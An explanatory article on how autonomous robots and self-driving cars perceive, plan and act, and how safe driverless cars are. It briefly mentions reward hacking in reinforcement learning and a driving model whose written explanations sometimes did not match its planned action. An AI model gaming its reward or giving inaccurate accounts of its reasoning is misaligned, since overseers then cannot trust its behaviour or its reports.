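# Autonomous robots and self-driving cars: how physical control advances together with perception, planning and language models

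## What a machine has to do to act on its own in the physical world

Embodied autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out tasks in the physical world without a person steering it. Self-driving cars have this ability, some of them well enough to run as taxis with nobody at the wheel. Delivery robots, drones that follow a person, and robot arms that pick up and place objects also have it to varying degrees. Embodied AI and physical AI are related terms that some researchers use interchangeably and others keep distinct. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

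Autonomy is narrower than automation. A welding robot on a production line works without a person steering it, and it may correct its own motion very precisely, but engineers have arranged the line so that nothing unexpected reaches it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, identifies decision-making as the difference. An autonomous robot works in surroundings nobody has prepared for it, meets situations its designers did not list, and has to choose an action from what its sensors detect. The textbook describes this as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, which roboticists also call sense-plan-act. Every action changes what the sensors detect next, so the cycle starts again.

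### Picking up a cup

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put a cup on a tray. The arm has a two-fingered gripper and a pair of cameras on its wrist. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. Its stages show what each step has to pass to the next.

The first step, perception, takes in two images of the table from slightly different positions, the person's spoken or typed instruction, and the current angles of the arm's joints. One model compares the two images and estimates how far away each pixel is. The software uses the camera's position on the wrist to turn those distances into a cloud of points in space. A second model proposes grasps, which are positions and orientations in which the gripper might hold something. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, then labels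 the objects and rewrites the instruction as a logical goal, here On(cup, tray). A fourth model marks the exact pixels that belong to the cup. Perception outputs the goal and a list of objects, each with a solid shape and some candidate grasps.

The planner uses that list to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal: move, pick, move while holding, place. If a drinks can blocks every grasp on the cup, the planner adds a step to move the can. It then chooses the grasp, the spot on the tray and the joint angles along the way, rejecting candidates that would hit something. The output is a timed trajectory that gives the position and speed of every joint at every instant, along with commands to open or close the gripper.

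Control turns the trajectory into motion. The controller compares each joint's actual position with its planned position and works out how hard each motor should push. An error of less than a centimetre can spoil a grasp. Shen and colleagues found the existing open-source controllers too imprecise and wrote their own, which keeps the gripper within 5 millimetres of its planned path. Other systems divide the job in much the same way. *RoboAware* (2026) has separate calls to locate the object, rank possible gripper positions, compute a smooth collision-free motion, and open or close the gripper.

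### Feedback, and why speed matters

The arm just described takes only one image of the table before it moves. Its controller keeps correcting the joints, but if the cup slips out of the gripper, the arm still completes the motion to the tray with the gripper empty. Engineers call this open-loop execution. In closed-loop control, the machine acts, senses the result and corrects its movement many times a second.

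The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the difference in one formula. Write x̄(t) for the planned state of the robot at time t and ū(t) for the planned command. Open-loop playback sends ū(t) whatever happens. A feedback controller measures the real state x(t) and sends

u(t) = ū(t) − K(t)(x(t) − x̄(t)),

where K(t) is a matrix that fixes how strongly each deviation changes each command. While the robot is on its planned path the bracket is zero and the two methods agree. Off the path, the extra term pushes the robot back. The correction only works nearby, because K(t) rests on an approximation of the robot's dynamics around the plan. After a hard knock the motors may reach their limits, or the correction may drive the arm into an obstacle, and then the robot needs a new plan.

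Feedback becomes less useful as it gets older. The delay between sensing something and acting on it is called latency. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, which is less than its own length. If the software takes two seconds to reason about the scene, the car covers 60 metres. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, takes another 60 metres, so the pause doubles the distance the car needs to stop. An arm moves shorter distances but has tighter tolerances. A gripper moving at half a metre a second uses up a 5-millimetre tolerance in a hundredth of a second. But an arm can usually stand still while its computer works. TiPToP takes between 7 and about 20 seconds for perception and planning in the real-world tasks that Shen and colleagues timed, which does no harm on a table where nothing moves.

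Machines that cannot stand still run their parts at different rates. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, object detection processes about 30 camera frames a second, a three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, and a planner issues new trajectories about ten times a second. The flight controller corrects the motion around 200 times a second, using motion sensors that may deliver 1,000 readings a second.

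Joining such parts is itself a problem. *Retriever* (2026), a software framework for robot systems, starts from two possible failures. If the whole chain waits for one slow model, the robot stutters, and if the parts run without coordination, they act on stale data. One remedy is the action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that a model outputs at once. A model that runs twice a second can then keep a 200-hertz controller supplied if each chunk covers a hundred control cycles. However, a chunk is a small open-loop plan, meaning that new observations don't change it once it is under way, so the longer the chunk, the longer the robot may be moving on an old picture of the world.

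### Modular and end-to-end systems

A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Shen and colleagues write it as aₜ = π(oₜ, qₜ | L), where the action a at time t depends on the camera images o and the joint positions q, given the instruction L. The formula does not specify what is inside π. In a modular system, perception, prediction, planning and control are separate programs with defined interfaces, as in the cup example. An end-to-end system is one trained network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into motion. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) traces end-to-end systems back to networks that copied human driving directly from camera images. It also describes a range of hybrids between the two approaches, such as a separate perception module followed by a learned controller. Gammelli and colleagues add that an end-to-end robot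 still has to see, decide and act, though its network has no visible border between these steps.

In a modular design, engineers can test and replace one module at a time and find out which one caused a failure. But separate modules take a lot of engineering, and *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) lists added planning delay as another drawback, especially when the robot needs frequent visual feedback. Modules can also pass on too little information. For example, TiPToP's default setting encloses each object in a simple convex shape, which suits a box but badly misrepresents a banana. *ImaginationPolicy* (2025) argues for end-to-end designs because training the whole chain jointly may work better than perfecting each part in isolation. However, an end-to-end network needs robot data to learn from, and its failures are hard to trace.

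Shen and colleagues compared the two designs by testing TiPToP against π0.5-DROID, an end-to-end vision-language-action model (a vision-language model trained further on robot data so that it outputs movements). π0.5-DROID was trained on 350 hours of demonstrations, runs at 15 hertz and processes new camera images as it moves. Over 165 trials in 28 scenes, some of them simulated, TiPToP succeeded 98 times and the end-to-end model 55 times. The end-to-end model did slightly better on simple pick-and-place, with 27 successes in 40 trials to TiPToP's 22. It did worse when the instruction needed interpretation, such as "pick up the largest toy" (10 of 40 to TiPToP's 26), and when the task had several steps (6 of 40 to TiPToP's 23). TiPToP was also faster in most of the scenes they timed, because the end-to-end model often hovered and retried grasps.

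TiPToP's developers ran some of these trials, and the trials included only one end-to-end model, so the totals are weak evidence about which design is better. The tasks where TiPToP did worse are more informative. It failed all ten attempts with a banana and a bin, while the end-to-end model succeeded nine times. With red cubes, where a slipped grasp required a second attempt, TiPToP succeeded in one of five trials and the end-to-end model in all five. Explicit planning helped to choose and order the actions, and constant visual feedback helped once contact had gone wrong.

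### Two ways to learn a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly. A person often supplies them by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the data are pairs of a situation and the expert's action in it, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to the expert's action. Nobody has to write down what a good grasp is. However, small errors lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes more errors.

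Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize a score, called a reward. The policy needs no expert to copy and can find solutions that no demonstrator showed. Gammelli and colleagues note that someone has to express the goal of the task as a formula, that the policy may collect the reward in a way nobody wanted, and that exploration can be expensive or dangerous on a real machine. A good simulator removes much of this expense and danger.

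### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) traces this surprising finding to the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. The pure reasoning programs of the time worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

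Moravec offered two reasons. The first is that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at it, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. The second is that computers lacked the necessary power. He estimated that a whole brain does the equivalent of ten trillion operations a second, and that the average computer of 1991 fell short of people in perception and movement by a factor of a million.

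The second reason has weakened. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is more than Moravec estimated but similar to a single H100, a processor widely used for AI. Erdil's remaining explanation is that the brain has better algorithms for skills that are both old and valuable for survival. A skill's age alone does not explain the pattern, because basic communication is old too and computers are far better at it. Erdil also argues that the human genome is much too small to store the brain's connections, so evolution must have improved how the brain learns rather than encoding the skills directly. Data matters too, because machines do well where they can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Erdil suggests that the pattern surprises people because we judge difficulty by how far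 the best performers outdo the rest, so a task almost everybody can do, such as picking up a cup, seems easy.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) rejects the paradox as a guide to future progress. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will show the paradox whether or not it holds in general. Early reasoning programs did well in closed worlds with complete rules but failed outside them. Computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem, improved abruptly around 2012 and 2013.

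Moravec's observation accurately describes the machines he knew, but it is a weak rule for forecasting. For example, it grouped perception with mobility, yet a breakthrough in recognising objects did not bring an equal one in handling them.

### Why driving and manipulation are different problems

A self-driving car has few controls, mainly steering, accelerator and brake, and engineers can predict well how it responds to them. The hard part is knowing what is around the car and what other road users will do next, at speed and with almost no room for error. Because the car has to avoid touching anything except the road, it needs to know where a cyclist is and where the cyclist is heading, but not how heavy the bicycle is.

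Robots manipulate objects through contact. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes manipulation, which aims to change the state of other objects, from locomotion, which mainly regulates the robot's own motion. Manipulation also involves more to control. One research hand that Moravec admired in 1991 had three fingers with three controlled joints each, making nine joints without the arm. Soft objects such as cloth also change shape as the fingers move them. Touching an object suddenly introduces forces that depend on friction and weight, which a camera cannot measure directly, and the fingers often hide the point of contact.

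Mistakes are also more serious in driving than in handling objects. An arm that drops one cup in a hundred may still be useful, particularly if it can pick the cup up again, but a car that hit something on one trip in a hundred would be off the road within days.

Better object recognition therefore solves much of a self-driving car's problem but less of a robot hand's. Shen and colleagues traced the causes of 55 failures in a further set of 173 TiPToP trials. The vision-language model caused 6, the planner 5, wrong object shapes 13, and missed or unstable grasps 31. Many of those grasps might have succeeded on a second try, so the count partly reflects the decision to have the robot look only once. It still fits the assessment in the Georgia Tech lecture *Modern Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that these models have brought common sense and open-ended instructions to robots, but that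 robustness, reliability and safety remain unsolved. Models that see, plan and use language have improved very quickly, and the future of autonomous machines largely depends on whether that progress carries over to physical skill or whether skill has to come from its own data and practice.

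## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into steering

A self-driving car measures its surroundings, identifies what is there, predicts what other road users will do next, chooses a path and steers along it. It repeats this cycle often, commonly about ten times a second. Early developers wrote a separate program for each step. Developers now train large parts of the chain together, and some have added models first trained on text and images from the web. The steps themselves have changed little, and the rest of this section follows one cyclist through them in order.

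### Cameras, radar and lidar

A camera records colour and fine detail, so software can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a single image doesn't record distance, so the software has to infer how far away a cyclist is. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, which gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

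Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and now runs driverless taxis, uses all three. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a further input, a detailed map made in advance. Because the map already contains the permanent layout, the car's computer can devote its processing to whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

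### From a detection to a forecast

Detection finds the objects in the current sensor readings and puts a box around each one. A typical box might represent a cyclist 25.61 metres ahead and 1.11 metres to one side, 1.86 metres tall, heading about 13 degrees away from the car's own direction. Tracking then links the boxes over time, for example by matching the cyclist's box with the one from a tenth of a second earlier, to work out each object's speed and direction of travel.

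Prediction starts from these tracks. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Waymo research models that take in five seconds of history and forecast the next eleven. The input contains each road user's position, heading, velocity and size, along with the road as a set of line segments and the recent state of the traffic lights. It contains no images, so the models can't use clues such as the cyclist glancing over her shoulder before she pulls out.

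The cyclist may ride straight on or swing out around a parked van, so one forecast isn't enough. The models produce many, using a method borrowed from language models. They cut motion into small standard displacements, called motion tokens, and generate a path one token at a time, as a language model generates a sentence word by word. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, calls trajectories sentences in a new language. If S is the scene, aₜᵐ the token of road user m at step t, and Aₜ the tokens of all road users at that step, then

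p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ p(aₜᵐ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S).

At each step, the models predict each road user's move independently, based on what all of them did in earlier steps. If a car slows down in one predicted future, a cyclist can pull out a moment later in that same future. The models forecast eight road users together in this way.

### Choosing a path and following it

A traditional planner generates candidate paths and scores each with hand-written costs for collision risk, discomfort and delay. Baniodeh and colleagues instead train the model further to plan for the car alone, given a rough route. The model draws 128 possible trajectories, and the software picks the one with the lowest score:

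score(yᵢ) = average distance from yᵢ to the 128 trajectories − α × (progress of yᵢ − average progress).

The first term favours the path most like the others, and α sets the weight given to progress. Choosing one of the sampled paths is safer than averaging them, because the average of a path that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may run straight into the obstacle. In Baniodeh and colleagues' simulations, the car followed only the first tenth of a second of each plan before the planner made a new one.

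Control turns the path into commands, which can conveniently be written as a list of accelerations and curvatures. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the curvature is 0.02 per metre, and a car with 2.9 metres between its axles has to turn its front wheels by about 3.3 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 2.9 × 0.02). Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature. On this bend it is a comfortable 2 metres per second squared at 36 kilometres an hour, but at 72 kilometres an hour it is 8, which is close to the limit of grip on a dry road. A feedback controller then keeps the car on the path by correcting the steering, motor and brakes.

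### From hand-written parts to joint training

Developers first used neural networks inside individual modules, for example to recognise pedestrians, and still wrote the rules connecting the modules by hand. Waymo says it once had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and detecting traffic light changes, and calls this arrangement unmaintainable at scale. Developers also designed the interfaces between modules around the situations they anticipated.

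Joint training removes much of this design work. When the final trajectory is wrong, the training procedure passes the correction back through the planner into perception, which learns to keep the information the planner uses. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI software at Tesla, argues for this approach because a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving that would be hard to write down, such as how much delay is acceptable to avoid discomfort.

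An end-to-end driving model usually outputs a trajectory, and a conventional controller still steers the car along it. The recorded path of a human-driven car can therefore serve as the training target, so nobody has to label the images.

Waymo rejects what it calls pure end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to trace. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, said of competitors' systems that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo's approach is closer to its competitors' than this suggests, because it also trains the model in its commercial cars end to end, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out.

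According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself. Waymo's model differs in also producing explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which keeps this information visible. A separate program in the car, the validation layer, checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it provides a second safeguard but does not prove that the car is safe.

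### What language models add

A car trained only on driving data will have learned from few examples of a vehicle on fire or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Models trained on the web have learned a great deal about both, but it is hard to turn that knowledge into a path for the car quickly enough.

Waymo's EMMA was an early attempt to have a language model handle the whole task, from camera images to a planned path. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) further trained Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, on driving logs. The model received camera images, plus a command such as "go straight" and the car's recent positions, both written as text, and it answered in text. In one published example, the car is moving at about 4 metres a second, and the model writes 25 pairs of coordinates covering the next five seconds. The first pair is 0.83 metres ahead and the last is 31.83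 metres ahead, so the plan is to speed up to roughly 8.5 metres a second.

EMMA could also generate an explanation before the path. The explanation described the scene, listed the important objects with their coordinates and behavior, and gave one of twelve driving decisions, such as "Brake, then keep low speed". This improved planning, but Hwang and colleagues found that quality hardly changed when the model generated the path first. This suggests that much of the benefit came from training the model to produce explanations.

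EMMA achieved the best results of its time on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, but Hwang and colleagues warn that many of those scenes can be solved by just extending the car's past motion. EMMA remained a research prototype. It processed no more than four frames, could not use lidar or radar, and was too slow. A version without written reasoning produced three outputs a second, and a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels 4.6 metres between outputs.

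In Waymo's later foundation model, the language model has a smaller role. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model trained using Gemini interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the next lane is free, geometry alone would allow the car to pass, but the vision-language model can signal it to turn around or take another route. In slides from 2026, Waymo lists the vision-language model's outputs as embeddings, rationales and text.

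The full model is too large for a car. Waymo trains small student models to reproduce the behaviour of large teacher models, a method called distillation, and the student models drive the car. Their structure mirrors that of the large model, which implies that the car runs a smaller version of its language component. But Waymo wrote in August 2026 that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial reasoning. In this design, they provide hints while faster networks control the car's motion. Waymo's descriptions do not include how often the hints arrive or how much they improve the driving.

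NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a vision-language-action model that writes a short explanation linking what it has detected to a decision, such as yielding to two cars at a stop sign. A second network then produces the path by refining random numbers, in a few steps, into about six seconds of accelerations and curvatures. This is much faster than writing coordinates as text. In road tests, the whole process, including the language part, ran in real time on board a research vehicle, taking 99 milliseconds.

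NVIDIA trained and evaluated the model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, plus 700,000 video segments with written explanations. On difficult scenes, the average distance between the recorded path and the best of six predicted paths was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained to output only paths. In 75 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than with the path-only version. The other road users in the simulation replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did.

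A written explanation can also be wrong. After the first stage of training, Alpamayo-R1 sometimes generated explanations that included causes not in the scene or didn't match the action it planned. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the text and the planned path, and agreement rose by 37%. This makes the explanations more useful for spotting errors, although the text can match the path without having caused it.

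The later versions are larger. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 8.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, for the language part and 2.3 billion for the part that generates the path. Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters in its language part and takes in images from cameras facing all around the car, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. It ranks first on LingoQA, which tests how well a model answers questions about driving scenes, not how well it drives. NVIDIA intends it for the cloud, where developers can distil it into smaller models for the car. Waymo also uses a large model to train the smaller one that drives the car.

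Wayve, a British company that licenses its driving software to carmakers, ran LINGO-2, a driving model that uses language, on public roads in 2024. *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Wood, 2024) reported that the model could comment on its driving as it went and change its behaviour in response to written instructions. This does not show that the software Wayve sells also produces language while it drives. In a press release quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), Wayve says its product runs entirely on the vehicle's own computers and sensors. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the software has to process tens of millions of input numbers ten times a second. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, shares some of Waymo's caution about end-to-end learning. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he argues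 that more data alone won't remove hallucinations and that the architecture itself has to be safe.

Tesla's network runs on the car's own computer and turns video from eight cameras into a path for the car to follow. Tesla publishes far less technical detail than Waymo or NVIDIA, so outsiders can't easily tell what role, if any, language plays in the network. Tesla's system differs most clearly from Waymo's in its sensors.

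### Scaling laws for prediction and planning

Language models improve in a regular way as developers add data and computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether driving models do too. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and trained 84 models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters. They measured the loss, which is low when a model has given high probability to what the road users really did. For the best model at each computing budget C, the loss followed

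L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞,

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and L∞ is a floor. The floor may reflect how unpredictable people are. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely that it comes from limited data, overlapping training examples and the sparse description of the scene.

They also worked out how best to divide additional computing power, C, between model size and training data. The ideal number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the ideal number of training examples as C^0.44, with margins of 0.08 and 0.06 on the exponents. Ten times the computing power is therefore best used to train a model about 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples. With the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data, perhaps because most driving is uneventful. The smaller size helps carmakers because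 small models react faster, but these models rely on another system to do the hard work of vision and give them a list of objects.

A model trained to imitate human drivers can have low prediction error and still drive badly, because small errors can build up once it controls the car. Earlier studies had often found little connection between prediction error and driving quality. Baniodeh and colleagues tested their models by having them drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, in traffic where some vehicles replayed recordings and others reacted to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, following a curve similar in shape to the loss curve.

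This is good evidence that, within one family of models, better prediction brings better simulated driving. The earlier studies compared models of different designs, so much more than scale varied. However, the measure is based on resemblance to a human driver, so a sensibly more cautious car could fail. The range of computing budgets, a little over a hundredfold, is also too narrow to establish a power law for driving failures, as Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that developers can now know "with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance. That claim goes further than the study, which did not measure driving on real roads.

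A self-driving car with good sensors can also collect training data from the road users around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, and these models still predicted the Waymo car's own path reasonably well. Ten miles of observed travel were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstration by the Waymo car itself.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

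The best case for using only cameras starts from the fact that people drive mainly by sight, on roads designed for it. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, and those cars can then supply data on the rare events that prediction models need. Developers also want to use large pre-trained models, but Hwang and colleagues note that these generally don't accept lidar or radar, and that there is much less lidar and radar data for training an equally good encoder. Readings from extra sensors can also conflict with the cameras, and the software then needs a way to choose between them.

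Combining cameras with lidar and radar adds direct distance measurements and makes it less likely that all the sensors will miss the same object. Lidar can detect a solid object 40 metres ahead, even in the dark and even if no neural network has learned to recognise it. If a camera system and a lidar system each missed one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. In practice, the misses are partly related because fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but radar covers some of that gap. Cameras as good as human eyes would still not give a car the human brain that interprets what a driver sees.

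Waymo's 200 million driverless miles show that a car with cameras, lidar, radar and a detailed map can drive itself in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo considers the choice of sensors settled by this record, but the record can't show that cameras alone would have failed, because no Waymo car drove those miles that way. When Tesla's Austin robotaxi pilot opened in June 2025, Tesla's record couldn't show that cameras were enough either, since, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes, the cars carried safety monitors. Comparing the two companies also mixes the effect of the sensors with that of maps, software and choice of streets. A fairer test would retrain one company's system without lidar and radar and count the additional failures on the same roads. Waymo has the data for such a test but doesn't include one in its ten published lessons.

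The choice of sensors also depends on the business. A taxi company can spread the price of a lidar over many rides a day, whereas a carmaker has to charge it to a single buyer. Wayve, which sells to carmakers, falls between the two camps. For a test ride on German roads reported by Driving Vision News (2026), it used a Ford Mustang Mach-E with cameras and radar, kept as close as possible to what a factory could build.

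## How safe and how widespread driverless cars are

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Researchers inside and outside the company have reached this conclusion by different methods. The evidence is weaker for deaths than for injuries, it leaves out freeways, and hardly any of it covers other companies.

### The insurance institute's study

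The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American motor insurers fund. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), used crash reports from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This federal regulator has required operators of automated vehicles to file the reports since 2021.

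Driverless-car operators report many minor incidents that ordinary drivers do not. Until 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. People leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand.

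The reports from July 2021 to December 2024 described 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads, or happened while a person was driving. That left 736, of which 159 passed the reasonable-person test, counting doubtful cases. Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. The human figures come from police records for the same urban areas and years, and both sets of figures exclude freeways.

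| Area | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below the human rate. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, though chance could explain that difference.

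We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had 2, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is partly due to differences in the human crash data. Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California, so the Phoenix figure for human drivers includes more minor crashes. The San Francisco figure for human drivers covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself.

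The result also depends heavily on the reasonable-person test. The researchers rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. However, only 16% of the rejected reports across all companies showed police involvement. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would give a rate of about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

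Some of the reduction in injuries is because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. This is a benefit if robotaxis replace other traffic, but not if their empty trips add to it.

### Waymo's own comparisons, and the choice of human driver

Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found that the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports that this second study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

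Waymo now updates these figures on its website, using similar methods. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

Waymo and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, but their underlying rates differ widely. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while the IIHS study reports 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes. For human drivers, it adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These adjustments matter most in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71, about five times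 the IIHS figure. Waymo's rate for its own cars is still about 55% below the IIHS rate for human drivers, which is the comparison least favourable to Waymo. The adjustments therefore don't fully explain the large reduction, but its exact size is uncertain.

Critics also object to using the average human driver as a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Domonoske reports in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professional drivers, or at least with drivers who are driving well. Waymo once took a similar view. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a search for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver", because outperforming drivers at their worst would prove too little.

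If dangerous drivers cover few miles, the IIHS figures imply that excluding them would erase Waymo's overall advantage only if they caused more than two-thirds of all crashes. In San Francisco, just over a third would be enough, so the objection is much harder to dismiss there. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either average or careful drivers. The first comparison shows roughly what would happen if Waymo replaced a city's existing traffic, and the second tests whether the car drives as well as it should.

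In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless cars with a narrower group of human drivers, those working for ride-hailing services in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than these drivers over its first million or so driverless miles. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since stopped its driverless service, had a much higher crash rate than they did.

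The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference in injury claims between them and human-driven vehicles. Critics also object that comparing them with an ageing human-driven fleet may mostly measure the effect of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found injury claims 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance.

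### How many miles are enough

Suppose that people die at a rate of λ per mile in crashes involving a fleet, and that these deaths are independent. The chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a fleet has to drive far enough without a death that this chance drops to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the cars would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars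 went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or longer to drive that far.

Waymo has now driven about that far. It had reached 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo, and added roughly 50 million in the next three months. But the simple rule applies only if there have been no deaths, and there has been at least one. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove away, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because human death rates also include people hit by someone else. With one death, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. If there are no more deaths, Waymo would reach that distance in the spring of 2027 at its mid-2026 pace.

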